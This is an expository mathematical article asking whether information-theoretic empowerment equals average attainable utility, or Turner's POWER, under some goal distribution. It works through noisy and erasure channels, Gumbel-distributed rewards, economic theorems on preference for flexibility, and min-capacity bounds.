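# Is empowerment the same as attainable utility under some distribution of goals?

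## What are empowerment and attainable utility, and what would make them equal?

Empowerment and attainable utility both measure how much an agent can do from its current state. The agent can be a robot, a program, an animal or a person, as long as it chooses actions and the world responds. Empowerment comes from information theory, is measured in bits, and is defined without reference to a goal. Attainable utility comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how agents collect reward, and is defined only for a given goal. Its average over many goals starts to resemble empowerment, because both tend to be high where the agent has many options and low where it is stuck. Whether the two are the same, with empowerment simply leaving the goals unstated, depends on the exact definitions and on what "the same" means.

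### States, rewards and discounting

Both definitions start from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. A reward function R represents a goal by giving each state a number. For example, the goal "be in the kitchen" becomes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts for 0.81, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

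The most an agent can expect to collect from state s, if it follows the best policy for R, is the optimal value V(s). It satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

In words, the agent collects the reward of its current state, picks the action with the highest expected future reward, and does the same in the next state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, write this equation and the definition of empowerment in the same notation. Both quantities depend on P, but only optimal value also depends on R.

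### From entropy to capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits because its result is easier to guess. H(p) stands for the entropy of a variable with two outcomes, one of which has probability p.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A). Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at random, and a lamp shows red for the first and green for the second. Before the press, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp's colour. Knowing which button is pressed removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp's colour doesn't depend on the button, the mutual information is 0.

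KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ). From the distribution (0.9, 0.1) to an even split, it is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. In the other direction it is 0.737 bits, so unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on direction. Mutual information is the average, over actions, of the KL divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the overall mix of outcomes. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) writes the definition in this form. An action carries more information the more its outcomes differ from the overall mix.

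The mutual information between actions and later states depends on how often the agent takes each action, which reflects its habits rather than its powers. Channel capacity removes this dependence. In information theory, a channel takes an input and returns an output with given probabilities; here the input is an action and the output is a later state. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce. For example, if two buttons turn a lamp red and a third turns it green, pressing all three equally often gives 0.918 bits, because red comes up twice as often as green. Pressing the green button half the time gives 1 bit, which is the capacity and is the same as it would be with only one red button.

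Capacity is the highest rate at which messages can get through a noisy channel with as few errors as one likes, provided the sender can use the channel many times. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), a preprint that language models largely drafted by its authors' own account, notes that the coding interpretation of empowerment also concerns repeated uses. But an agent in a given state often acts only once, so half a bit of capacity does not guarantee that it can bring about any particular outcome when it acts.

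### Why anyone wanted a measure without goals

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that designers of adaptive systems had to invent and tweak a utility function for every new case. Animals face a similar problem. Evolution gives organisms sparse feedback, mainly through death, and can hardly prepare them for each situation separately. The three researchers hypothesized that some local, universal utility function helps individuals survive despite this. They noticed that quantities that matter to particular creatures, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank or the money in a person's bank account, all give the creature more options as they increase. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

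Counting the available actions would be the obvious measure. It fails because different actions may have the same result, and because the same action may turn out differently on different occasions. Capacity deals with both. In their companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define the n-step empowerment of a state as

Emp(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ)

where A₁…Aₙ is a sequence of n actions starting in s, Sₙ is what the agent's sensor shows after the last of them, and the maximum runs over all ways of assigning probabilities to sequences. The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not look until the end. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment. One that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit. The authors' advice to such an agent was "everything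 else being equal, keep your options open", and the measure's chief merit in their eyes was that it ignores the task and the "meaning" of states.

In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for fitness, but neither link is a theorem. They acknowledge that the biological hypotheses remain unproven, and that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a desired goal state that has low empowerment.

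Whoever applies the definition must still choose the horizon n and the sensor. The choice of sensor can change an agent's empowerment even when the physics stays the same. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid where it could step in four directions or stay put, and computed its five-step empowerment. Because the outcomes were certain, this was the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end results, and it came to 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that the agent could push. If the sensor reported the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box; if it reported only the agent's own position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits across the grid. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses this original form of the definition, with the same open-loop sequence of actions, and describes the sensor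 as picking out the components that the agent "seeks to control". That phrase suggests that choosing the sensor involves something like a preference, although empowerment is free of goals once that choice is made.

### Two unreliable switches

Two small devices are enough to test most claims about what empowerment is. Each has two actions, "up" and "down", and fails with some probability, but they differ in what failure looks like.

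The noisy switch, known in information theory as the binary symmetric channel, has two outcomes, up and down, and with probability p it does the opposite of what the agent intended. Whichever action the agent takes, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome is H(p). Before the action is known, the uncertainty is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the agent chooses the two actions equally often. So the empowerment is 1 − H(p), which is 0.531 bits at p = 0.1, 0.189 bits at p = 0.25, and 0 at p = 0.5, where the outcome is a coin toss. The KL calculation above gives the same answer, since each action at p = 0.1 produces a 0.9 to 0.1 split, compared with an even split averaged over both actions.

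The jamming switch, or binary erasure channel, has a third outcome, a visible jam, which occurs with probability e. Otherwise the switch works as intended. A jam reveals nothing about the intended action, and any other outcome reveals it completely. If the agent chooses the two actions equally often, an observer learns 1 bit with probability 1 − e and nothing otherwise. No other mix of actions gives more information on average, so the empowerment is 1 − e bits.

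| Probability of failure | Noisy switch (bits) | Jamming switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a failure rate of 0.1, both switches do what was intended nine times in ten, but the switch that jams gives 0.9 bits of empowerment and the noisy switch gives only 0.531. They differ because a jam is recognisable as a failure, whereas a flipped switch looks exactly like the success of the opposite intention. Both numbers appear in a worked case that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built for another purpose. Their interface delivers whichever of two goals a person is pursuing with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a failure that is the same for both goals, so the outcome carries 0.9 bits about the goal. They also prove that a success rate of 0.9 at two such goals guarantees at least 0.531 bits, whatever the failures look like,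 and the noisy switch gives exactly that minimum.

### Attainable utility and POWER

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) called the optimal value function, the V(s) of Bellman's equation for a given reward function R, "attainable utility". To stop artificial agents from causing side effects, they penalised an agent for changing how well it could do at a set of auxiliary goals. Drawing those goals at random worked in their small grid worlds, and in one case five were enough. They took this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others, which would make an average over goals useful.

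Let D be a goal distribution, meaning a probability distribution over reward functions. Average attainable utility is the mean of V(s) over reward functions drawn from D. The agent learns its goal and chooses the best policy for it before the average is taken. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the "up" or "down" position of a perfectly reliable switch gives a reward of 1. An agent that knows the result always gets the reward, so the average attainable utility is 1. An agent that had to commit to a position before learning the result would average one half. The difference is the value of having a choice, and without it average attainable utility would not resemble empowerment.

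Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, refined the average in two respects. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their corrected measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · mean over D of [V(s) − R(s)]

In their example, every state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent can only stay forever, has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to one neighbour and remain there has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. If the neighbour always sends the agent back, so that the agent can be there at most every other step, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

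These values hold only for the uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on the single goal "be in the dead end" gives the dead end the highest POWER of any state. They argue in an appendix that POWER suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does, but they do not claim that it removes the need to choose D.

### Three senses of "equal"

The strictest claim is that the two measures give the same number at every state, perhaps after a fixed conversion from units of reward to bits.

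A weaker claim is that they rank states the same way, so that whenever one state has more empowerment than another, it also has more average attainable utility. This holds if one measure is an increasing function of the other, even if their values differ. For example, the logarithm of a quantity ranks states exactly as the quantity does.

Another claim is that an agent maximising either measure would behave in the same way. Identical rankings guarantee this when every action has a certain outcome, but not when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one measure assigns three states the values 1, 4 and 8, and the other assigns them the base-2 logarithms of those values, 0, 2 and 3. The agent can go to the middle state for sure or toss a coin between the other two. The coin toss is worth 4.5 against 4 on the first measure, and 1.5 against 2 on the second, so an agent maximising the first would toss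 the coin and an agent maximising the second would not. Two measures can also agree on the best option but rank the others differently. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scored rankings and best states separately when they compared empowerment with goal-based quantities in random simulated environments. The rankings broadly agreed, but the choice of best state matched only about half the time.

"Maximising" empowerment can mean moving towards states of high empowerment or acting out the mix of actions that achieves the capacity, as Leibfried and colleagues point out. On the noisy switch, an agent that did the second would choose between up and down at random, with equal probability, for ever, and so would not be pursuing any goal. Salge and colleagues are clear that an empowerment-driven agent does the first, working out what it could do without actually doing it. Attainable utility has a similar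 ambiguity, because seeking POWER differs from pursuing a goal drawn from D. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one of two actions leads to POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. The fair comparison is between an agent that seeks states of high empowerment and one that seeks states of high average attainable utility.

### Why a match can be worthless

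Any single value of empowerment is easy to reproduce. Suppose a fair coin decides which outcome of the noisy switch is rewarded. At p = 0.1, the agent gets the reward with probability 0.9, so a reward of 0.59 makes the average attainable utility 0.531, which equals the empowerment to three decimal places. We can choose this reward freely because the scale of reward is a convention, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But at p = 0.25 the same reward gives 0.44, while the empowerment is 0.189. A reward of 2.28, with 1.52 subtracted whatever the outcome, fits both cases, but at p = 0.5 it gives −0.38, while the empowerment is 0. Matching the values is no evidence that the two quantities are the same if there are as many adjustable constants as cases to fit.

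A more thorough cheat is to build empowerment into the reward, so that a single reward function matches it at every state of any environment. The reward of each state is its empowerment minus γ times the highest expected empowerment that the agent can reach in one step. With that reward, the only solution to Bellman's equation is V(s) = Emp(s). At a fork where the agent can choose between two dead ends, for example, one-step empowerment is 1 bit, and the dead ends have 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 for being at the fork and nothing for anything it does next. Whoever writes this reward has to compute empowerment first, and would have to recompute it if the fork lost one of its branches. POWER leaves out the reward of the current state, so it gives the fork 0 under this goal.

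A serious claim that the two are equal has to assign fixed rewards to outcomes. The same goal distribution must then work for every state and for every set of options that leads to the same outcomes. For example, it must work for the noisy switch at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.25, since only the switch's reliability differs. Alternatively, the goals may vary from state to state if the claim includes a rule for how they vary. If that rule used only the transition probabilities and could be stated without first calculating empowerment, we would learn something new about what empowerment rewards. A rule that picks whatever goals give the right answer has the same flaw as the prize of 0.59.

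## Do the two measures agree when every action has a certain outcome?

When every action has a certain outcome, an agent that can bring about k different outcomes has an empowerment of log k. Average attainable utility also rises with k, provided the goal distribution treats all outcomes alike, so the two measures rank states in the same order. For one particular distribution, they have the same values. But the rankings agree for so many goal distributions that the agreement is weak evidence about which goals, if any, empowerment represents. Those distributions can also lead to different choices when the agent has to take a risk.

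### Empowerment as a count of outcomes

Suppose an agent in state s can bring about k distinct outcomes, each through at least one action or sequence of actions. Mutual information is H(S) − H(S | A), and here H(S | A) is zero, because anyone who knows the action also knows the outcome. What remains is H(S), the entropy of the outcome. It is at most log k, and it reaches log k when all k outcomes are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions at random. Hence

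Emp(s) = log k

which is in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is the natural logarithm, ln (1 nat is 1.443 bits). Salge and colleagues state this result for the readings of the agent's sensor, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove it for action sequences of any fixed length.

The count is of outcomes, not actions, so the lamp with two red buttons and one green gives only 1 bit. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) derive the general rule that the mix of action sequences achieving capacity makes all reachable end states equally likely. Choosing actions uniformly does this only in special cases, such as when every sequence ends in a different state.

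In most of their paper, Ji and colleagues use a variant of empowerment that replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. At every step, the process stops with probability 1 − γ. Suppose the agent can move at once to any of K states and then stays there. With probability 1 − γ, the process stops before the agent has moved, and the observed state gives no information about its choice. Empowerment under this variant is therefore γ log K. With eight states and γ = 0.9, this is 2.7 bits rather than 3, but empowerment still increases with the number of states.

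### Average attainable utility under four goal distributions

To compare average attainable utility in the same setting, we can give each outcome a reward and reward nothing else. The attainable utility of a state with k reachable outcomes is then the largest of those k outcomes' rewards, and the average attainable utility is the expected value of that maximum. Let n be the total number of outcomes, including those the agent can't reach from its current state.

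The simplest goals are target-state goals, which give a reward of 1 for one particular state and 0 for every other state. If each of the n outcomes is equally likely to be the target, the agent succeeds whenever the target is among the k outcomes it can reach, so its average attainable utility is k/n.

Suppose instead that every outcome has its own independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The largest of k rewards is below x only if all k are, which has probability xᵏ. The expected value of the largest reward is the area between this curve and 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues calculated values of 1/2 and 2/3 for POWER, which are the cases k = 1 and k = 2.

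Independent exponential rewards with a mean of 1 can take any positive value, though large ones are rare. We can find the average maximum of k such rewards by treating them as the lifetimes of k light bulbs whose chance of failing does not change with age. The average wait for the first failure is 1/k. The average wait from then until the second is 1/(k − 1), and so on, up to 1 for the last bulb. The longest lifetime is the sum of these waits, so it averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

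The two measures match most closely when rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood in a year. A standard Gumbel reward is below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). The expected maximum of k independent rewards of this kind is exactly ln k + γ, where γ ≈ 0.577.

| Reachable outcomes (k) | Empowerment (bits) | Empowerment (nats) | Random target, n = 10 | Uniform rewards | Exponential rewards | Gumbel rewards |
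|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 1.270 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.386 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.083 | 1.964 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.079 | 0.8 | 0.889 | 2.718 | 2.657 |

Every column rises from top to bottom, so all four goal distributions rank states as empowerment does. Whenever swapping any two outcomes leaves the goal distribution unchanged, average attainable utility depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach, and an extra outcome never lowers it. If rewards are independent and all follow the same distribution, an extra outcome raises the average unless the rewards are constant, because its reward may exceed all the others. This includes the normally distributed rewards that Ji and colleagues use. For the standard normal distribution, the expected maximum of 1, 2, 4 and 8 draws is 0, 0.564, 1.029 and 1.424.

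The agreement depends on two conditions. First, the rewards must be assigned to the same outcomes that the sensor can distinguish. If the sensor reports eight positions only as "left" or "right", empowerment is 1 bit, but an agent whose goals concern exact positions still benefits from being able to reach all eight. Second, the agent must be rewarded only for its final outcome. POWER meets this second condition if the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there, because the best plan is then to go to the best state and remain. In larger deterministic worlds, rewards along the way complicate the comparison. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), conjectures only that empowerment sets a lower limit on POWER in these worlds, because the agent can at least choose the best state it can reach after a given number of steps.

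### Why Gumbel rewards give the logarithm

The Gumbel result takes three lines of algebra. The probability that a single reward is at most x is

exp(−e⁻ˣ)

Since the rewards are independent, the probability that all k are at most x is this expression multiplied by itself k times:

exp(−k · e⁻ˣ)

And because k is the same as e to the power ln k, we can move it into the exponent:

exp(−e^−(x − ln k))

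This is the formula for a single Gumbel reward, with x − ln k in place of x. The best of k Gumbel rewards therefore has the same distribution as one Gumbel reward plus ln k. A single reward has a mean of 0.577 (Euler's constant), so the best of k has a mean of ln k + 0.577.

If we subtract 0.577 from every reward, average attainable utility equals empowerment in nats, and if we then multiply by 1.443, it equals empowerment in bits. The same goal distribution works for every state of every deterministic world with finitely many outcomes. We can define this distribution without first calculating empowerment, so it avoids the circularity of a reward built from empowerment.

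Among independent rewards with a common distribution, only the Gumbel, possibly shifted or rescaled, makes the two measures agree. Let Q(u) be the value that a single reward stays below with probability u. The expected best of k rewards is k times the integral of Q(u) · uᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. These integrals are the moments of Q, which together determine Q, so two different reward distributions can't have the same expected maximum for every k. Dependent rewards allow a little more freedom. For instance, adding the same random amount, with a mean of zero, to every outcome's reward doesn't change the expected maximum.

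These goals are unusual because a Gumbel reward has no upper limit, while Turner and colleagues define POWER only for rewards within fixed bounds. The averages still exist, but part of the value of a large set of outcomes comes from the small chance that one of them has a very high reward.

Economists who study how people choose between a few distinct options know a more general version of this formula as the "logsum". Suppose a traveller can go by bus, train or car. In the standard model, option j has a typical value vⱼ, which the economist estimates, plus an independent Gumbel term for whatever the economist can't observe about this traveller's taste. The same algebra gives the expected value of the traveller's best option:

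ln(e^v₁ + e^v₂ + … + e^vₖ) + 0.577

When a new bus line opens, the increase in the logsum measures travellers' average gain. If all the typical values are 0, every term in the sum is 1 and the logsum is ln k, which is also the empowerment of an agent that can reach k outcomes in a deterministic world. A traveller with these typical values chooses each of the k destinations equally often, and the same uniform mix of outcomes achieves the channel's capacity. Adding a third destination raises the logsum by 0.405, but adding a ninth raises it by only 0.118.

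### A choice between rooms

These diminishing gains matter when the agent has to choose between risky ways of gaining options. For example, it might have to choose between two doors. One leads to a room with four exits. The other is equally likely to lead to a room with one exit or a room with nine. Each exit leads to a different outcome with certainty, and the agent learns its goal only once it is inside a room.

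The usual way to compare the doors is to average the measure over the rooms behind them. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average. Ji and colleagues likewise define an empowerment-seeking policy as one that maximises the expected empowerment of the states it visits. Here are the results for the two doors, and for a variation with only three exits in the sure room.

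| Measure | Coin toss, 1 or 9 exits | Sure 4 exits | Sure 3 exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.585 | 2 | 1.585 |
| Random target, n = 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Uniform rewards | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Exponential rewards | 1.914 | 2.083 | 1.833 |
| Gumbel rewards | 1.676 | 1.964 | 1.676 |

An agent that maximises empowerment takes the four sure exits. An agent that expects a random target among the ten outcomes tosses the coin, because it can then reach five of them on average. Neither agent has made a mistake, but when the target is random, each extra reachable outcome adds the same one-in-ten chance of success, so the coin toss is the better choice. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the four sure exits.

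Empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so doubling that number always adds 1 bit, whether from one to two or from four to eight. Likewise, going from one exit to three adds as much as going from three to nine, so a coin toss between one exit and nine is worth exactly as much as three sure exits. An agent that maximises empowerment is therefore indifferent between the doors, which makes the variation with three exits a more sensitive test. With exponential rewards, the coin toss is slightly better, and with uniform rewards, the three exits are better. Only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the tie, because attainable utility under it differs from empowerment by a constant.

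If the goals treat all outcomes alike, the coin toss is never worth more than five sure exits. An extra outcome helps only when its reward is higher than those of all the outcomes already available, and this happens less often, and by smaller amounts, as their number grows. Each outcome therefore adds at most as much as the one before. With random targets, the coin toss is worth exactly five sure exits. A designer who chooses empowerment as the measure adopts a much more cautious attitude to gaining options, even though the definition of empowerment mentions no goals.

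### The value of a menu when tastes are unknown

Economists faced the same problem before anyone had defined empowerment, when they asked how a person should value a menu, a set of options from which they will later pick one. If the person's tastes are known, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Someone who prefers fish to steak gains nothing from having steak on the menu. But many people would rather book a restaurant that serves both than one that serves only fish or only steak, and no single fixed taste explains this.

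Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied rankings in which a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be better than either alone. He proved that a person with such a ranking behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by its best item, averaged over the tastes they might turn out to have. If we read "outcomes reachable from here" for "menu" and "reward functions" for "tastes", the value of a menu is average attainable utility.

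The theorem also requires that an option that adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing after the menu has grown. A person who considers two options no better than one, but three better than two, breaks this rule. Gorno and Natenzon relax it in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*. They show that any ranking in which extra options never hurt can be represented in terms of uncertain tastes, if the person is extremely pessimistic about which tastes will arise.

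In a deterministic world, log k meets all of Kreps's conditions. So some distribution of goals must rank states the same way empowerment does, and finding one is no evidence of a special link between empowerment and goals. Kreps's theorem also doesn't determine which goals these are, as the four distributions in the table illustrate. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by letting a person choose among menus of lotteries as well as menus of sure things. The person's choices then determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes.

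Nehring (1999) considered risks like those of the two doors, where chance decides which menu a person gets. He characterised people who maximise the expected value of their best choice by a condition that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". In his setting, an observer who wants to know which goals lie behind an agent's liking for options can tell the distributions of goals apart by watching it choose between gambles, as in the room with three exits. Watching it choose between menus it is certain to get is not enough, because every symmetric distribution gives the same ranking of those menus.

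### When some outcomes matter more than others

All of these matches rely on treating outcomes alike, and economists have examined that assumption closely. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank menus by the freedom they offer, regardless of what the person likes. They started from three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
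- A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, leaves their order unchanged.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts options. For example, {bus, train} must rank equal to {car, bicycle}. The bus alone and the car alone offer equal freedom, so adding the train to each makes {bus, train} equal to {car, train}. The train alone and the bicycle alone are also equal, so adding the car to each makes {car, train} equal to {car, bicycle}. The same steps show that all menus of two are equal, and they work for larger menus too. Since {bus, train} offers more freedom than {bus}, adding the car to both shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and repeating this step covers larger menus.

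Empowerment in a deterministic world also satisfies the axioms, so objections to this ranking of menus are also objections to empowerment. Pattanaik and Xu called the principle of counting "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the result mainly to the axiom that all single options are equal. He weakened the other two, requiring only that extra options never reduce freedom and that adding the same option to two menus never upsets their order. The only rankings that satisfied the weakened axioms were counting, counting up to some cap, and treating all menus as equal.

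Foster gives an example, based on the economist Amartya Sen, with two menus. One has a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other has a bad, an awful and a dismal one. An agent choosing among the three outcomes on either menu would have an empowerment of 1.585 bits. Yet every preference that Foster allows in the example ranks each option on the first menu above each option on the second.

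Foster also considers a person who thinks every ordering of the options is possible and knows nothing about how likely each ordering is. That person can be certain that one menu is at least as good as another only if it contains every option on the other. Likewise, if state A offers every outcome that state B does, A is at least as good as B for every goal, so no goal distribution can rank B higher. This conclusion requires neither empowerment nor symmetry. But when each state offers an outcome that the other lacks, the comparison depends on how likely and how valuable the different goals are.

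If all orderings are equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself, then ranking menus by the expected value of their best option is again the same as counting their options, as Foster notes. For a menu of k options out of n, that expected value is k(n + 1)/(k + 1), which is n + 1 times the result for uniform rewards. With ten options in total, a menu of one is worth 5.5 and a menu of four is worth 8.8. Foster takes this as evidence of how unrealistic the assumptions behind counting are.

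When some outcomes are more likely to be goals than others, empowerment and average attainable utility can rank states in opposite ways. Suppose that "home" is the goal with probability 0.55, and each of nine other places with probability 0.05. An agent that can reach only home has zero empowerment and an average attainable utility of 0.55. An agent that can reach eight of the other places has 3 bits of empowerment but an average attainable utility of 0.40.

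The logsum can account for differences in quality because it adds weights instead of counting options, much as Foster suggests for menus. An option with a typical value of 3 has a weight of e³, so it counts as much as about 20 ordinary options. By itself it gives a logsum of 3.577 (including the constant), compared with 2.657 for eight ordinary options. But someone has to supply the weights, which describe what the agent is likely to want.

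Counting also ignores how similar the options are, so a choice between a red car and a blue car offers as much freedom as a choice between a car and a train. The Gumbel calculation gives the same answer only if the rewards for the two cars are independent. A traveller who doesn't care about colour always values the two cars equally, so adding a blue car to a red car and a train leaves the value at ln 2 + 0.577, whereas counting three options would give ln 3 + 0.577.

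Ji and colleagues give an example in which empowerment is high but the agent's choice barely affects its expected reward. They place K reachable states within a small distance ε of a central point and consider only rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The expected rewards of any two choices then differ by at most 2γε. With K = 1,024, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their variant of empowerment is 9 bits, but the bound is only 0.018. Adding more states within the same distance raises empowerment without limit but doesn't change this bound.

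In the most extreme case, which doesn't require distances, the total variance of the rewards stays fixed, but every goal in the distribution rewards all K reachable outcomes equally. Empowerment is still γ log K, but being able to choose between the outcomes adds nothing to the agent's expected reward.

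## Is empowerment the average chance of reaching a randomly chosen state?

In a deterministic world, an agent that can bring about k of n outcomes reaches a randomly chosen one with probability k/n, and its empowerment is log k. When outcomes are uncertain, the average chance of reaching a random target only sets an upper limit on empowerment. Two devices can give an agent the same average chance but very different empowerment, and a device that gives a better average chance than another can give less empowerment.

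### The best chance of each outcome

Suppose each of n outcomes is equally likely to be the target. The agent learns the target, acts once, and gets 1 if it hits the target and 0 otherwise. It can do no better than take the action most likely to produce that outcome. Let M(s′) stand for the highest probability with which any action produces outcome s′:

M(s′) = max over a of P(s′ | s, a)

This is the attainable utility of the goal "reach s′", so the average attainable utility is

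(1/n) · Σ M(s′)

where the sum runs over all n outcomes. The formula also covers an agent with several steps, if the maximum runs over policies and the target counts only at the end.

On the noisy switch, the agent can produce whichever of "up" or "down" it chooses with probability 1 − p, so the sum is 2(1 − p). On the jamming switch, it can produce whichever position it chooses with probability 1 − e, and a jam occurs with probability e whatever it does, so the sum is 2(1 − e) + e = 2 − e.

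The sum is never less than 1, because the probabilities of any single action already add up to 1. Even an agent with no control at all hits a random target with probability 1/n. Multiplying the average by n removes this baseline and leaves an effective number of outcomes to choose from, which is 1 for an agent with no control and k for an agent that can bring about k outcomes with certainty. For the noisy switch at p = 0.2, it is 1.6. The logarithm of this number is the order-infinity capacity:

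C∞(s) = log Σ M(s′)

It ranks states exactly as the average chance of success does, as long as n is the same for all of them.

Among goal distributions with no negative rewards and the same mean reward r for every outcome, target-state goals give the highest average attainable utility. For each goal, the best action earns at most the sum of M(s′) · R(s′), so average attainable utility can't exceed r times the sum of the M(s′). Target-state goals, with r = 1/n, reach this limit because the agent only has to aim at one outcome for each goal. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the limit for the noisy switch at p = 0.1 is 0.9, but average attainable utility is 0.633.

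### One guess at a secret

Researchers in information security arrived at the same sum while studying leaks, such as when an eavesdropper tries to guess a password from the timing of someone's keystrokes. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) describes how earlier work in computer security led to the measure. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, measured a leak by the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises the chance of guessing a secret correctly. Braun and co-authors then considered the worst case over all probability distributions of the secret.

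For an agent, the secret is its action and the observation is the outcome. If the agent chooses among m actions with equal probability, an observer who guesses the action before seeing the outcome is right with probability 1/m. After seeing the outcome, the observer guesses the action most likely to have caused it and is right with probability (1/m) · Σ M(s′), which is higher by a factor of Σ M(s′). No other distribution over actions gives a larger factor. For the noisy switch at p = 0.2, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6.

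Computer scientists call the logarithm of this factor min-capacity (surveyed in Smith 2011). Issa and colleagues call it maximal leakage and apply it more broadly. Their eavesdropper may want to guess any feature of the secret, and the system's designer doesn't know in advance which one. If ℓ bits leak, observation can multiply the chance of guessing any such feature by up to 2^ℓ. The same limit holds if the eavesdropper gets several guesses or only needs an approximate answer.

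The name "order-infinity" comes from a family of information measures due to the statistician Robin Sibson. Each has an order α, and for a given mix of actions π(a) its value is

α/(α − 1) · log Σ over s′ of [Σ over a of π(a) · P(s′ | a)^α]^(1/α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes mutual information, and its maximum over all mixes of actions is empowerment. As α grows, the most likely action dominates each inner sum, and in the limit only M(s′) remains. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives the limit in the same form as above, the logarithm of a sum of maximum probabilities. So empowerment and the average chance of hitting a random target belong to the same family, at orders 1 and infinity.

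### Why empowerment can't be higher

Empowerment never exceeds the order-infinity capacity. To prove it, let π be any mix of actions, and let p(s′) be the overall probability of outcome s′ under that mix. Then

I(A; S) = Σ π(a) P(s′ | a) log [P(s′ | a) / p(s′)] ≤ Σ p(s′) log [M(s′) / p(s′)]

≤ log Σ p(s′) · M(s′) / p(s′) ≤ log Σ M(s′)

The first line replaces each P(s′ | a) inside the logarithm with M(s′), which is at least as large. The second line uses Jensen's inequality. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The result holds for every mix of actions, including the one that achieves the capacity.

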